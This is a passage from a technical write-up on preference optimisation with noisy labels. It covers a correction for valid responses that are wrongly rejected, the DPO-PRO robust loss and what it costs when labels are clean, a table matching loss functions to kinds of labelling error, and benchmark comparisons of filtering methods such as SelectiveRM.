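### Applying the correction to dinners

A similar derivation works for pairs of a gold answer and an unchecked response. Let $h$ be the share of rejected responses that are valid. The right loss for a valid one is the tie loss, $\tfrac{1}{2}[\ell(m) + \ell(-m)] = \ell(m) + \tfrac{1}{2}m$. The corrected average is then

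$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{all}}[\ell(m)] + \tfrac{h}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_v[m]$$

where $\mathbb{E}_v$ is the average over pairs whose rejected response raters have confirmed as valid. With $h = 0.12$, the extra term is 0.06 times the average margin on those pairs. It penalises a wide margin between the curry and the soup, and the soup stands in for the valid dinners that nobody has found.

The confirmed responses must be a random sample of the valid ones, which a random audit provides. Gold answers that are all curries aren't a random sample. The correction failed on enlarged hearts for the same reason.

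Kobayashi and colleagues didn't test this version. With only 24 confirmed responses, a model could memorise them and drive their margins far below 0 without scoring other valid dinners any better. Counting each confirmed margin as 0 once it turns negative would stop training from pushing it further down, but only more confirmed responses would help with the memorising.

### What robustness costs when the labels are right

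A robust loss gives up some of what correct labels could teach. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, provide a striking example. Their method, DPO-PRO, starts from an estimated probability $q$ that the first response is better, for instance from repeated judge calls. It then trains against the least favourable probability within a set distance:

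$$\hat p = q \pm \sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}$$

The sign is chosen to increase the current loss, $\rho$ sets how far $\hat p$ moves from $q$, and $\hat p$ stays between 0 and 1. With $\rho = 0.1$, a pair with $q = 0.99$ has a target margin of 3.1 instead of 4.6, and one with $q = 0.7$ has a target of 0.2 instead of 0.8. For any $q$ between about 0.35 and 0.65, the target is exactly 0, so the method treats uncertain pairs as ties. If the builder has only yes/no labels, $q$ is 0 or 1, the square root is 0, and DPO-PRO is identical to ordinary DPO. It therefore has no added effect on gold-answer data until a judge has compared the responses.

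In one experiment, a language model turned a health programme's priorities into a scoring rule to decide which mothers should get a phone call. The table gives win rates against the rules in the training data, as scored by a judge model.

| Labels | DPO | Dr-DPO | DPO-PRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 55.0% | 40.0% | 35.3% |
| Preferences mixed with 30% reversed ones | 45.0% | 54.8% | 63.9% |

On clean data, plain DPO beat DPO-PRO by 15 to 20 points. But DPO-PRO's win rate rose by 28.6 points when the researchers added noise, and a robust loss alone can't explain that rise. Results may vary a lot between runs, so it's uncertain how much worse DPO-PRO is on clean data.

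The robust loss reduced performance less on UltraFeedback. With clean labels, DPO won 43.8% of comparisons when scored with a judge model, while DPO-PRO won 40.3% to 43.2%, depending on $\rho$. When scored with a reward model, the best DPO-PRO setting was ahead, at 32.6% to DPO's 29.8%. With 30% noise, DPO was slightly ahead of every DPO-PRO setting on both measures, although Kim and colleagues write that their method led at all noise levels on the reward model's scores. These mixed results are a reason to train with the ordinary loss as well, and to keep the robust one only if it does better on confirmed labels.

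### Matching the loss to the error

| Error in the data | Loss | What the builder must know or estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Random flips at a known rate | Label smoothing or robust DPO | The flip rate |
| Random flips at an unknown rate | Symmetric loss | Only that fewer than half the labels are wrong |
| Annotators of differing reliability | RE-PO | Who gave each label, and a starting guess at their reliability |
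| Labels that contradict similar examples | SelectiveRM | The share of labels to keep |
| Uncertain preferences | DPO-PRO | A preference probability for each pair, and $\rho$ |
| Ties | Rao-Kupper or Davidson | Which pairs are ties, and how large a difference people overlook |
| Valid responses that are always rejected | PU-DPO or a similar correction | The share of hidden valid responses, and a random sample of confirmed ones |

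### Filtering compared with robust losses

The tests of SelectiveRM provide the most direct comparison. The researchers flipped labels in three datasets and trained small reward models with SelectiveRM and 16 other methods, some of which correct the loss and some of which select examples. The table gives the mean squared error on clean test labels for a few of the methods (lower is better).

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
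|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 0.083 | 0.120 | 0.089 |
| F-correction (corrects the loss with estimated flip rates) | 0.080 | 0.117 | 0.083 |
| Co-Teaching (drops examples with a high loss) | 0.080 | 0.116 | 0.082 |
| CSGN (corrects the loss, with error rates that vary by example) | 0.070 | 0.112 | 0.065 |
| SelectiveRM (drops examples that are expensive to match) | 0.063 | 0.107 | 0.057 |

The simple correction and the simple filter perform about equally well, and the more elaborate version of each does better. How well a method models the labelling errors seems to matter more than whether it corrects or discards the affected pairs. In a separate test of SelectiveRM's parts on HelpSteer, letting the solver leave out examples reduced the error from 0.079 to 0.065, and adding the embeddings reduced it only to 0.063.

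These results concern injected flips and single responses. For one-sided noise, the closest evidence is Dr-DPO's poor result on the X-ray reports. Dr-DPO works like a soft filter, and Kobayashi and colleagues attribute its failure partly to consistent errors, because a model trained on them doesn't give the mislabelled pairs a noticeably higher loss. A filter that relies on the training loss would have the same problem, but checking the user's constraints would avoid it because that doesn't depend on what the model has learned from the labels.

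None of these studies compares that kind of screening with a robust loss on the same preference data. A builder can compare them by training four models, one for each combination of data (screened or unscreened) and loss (ordinary or robust), with the same number of pairs in each run. The builder can then test all four models on valid alternatives as well as gold answers.
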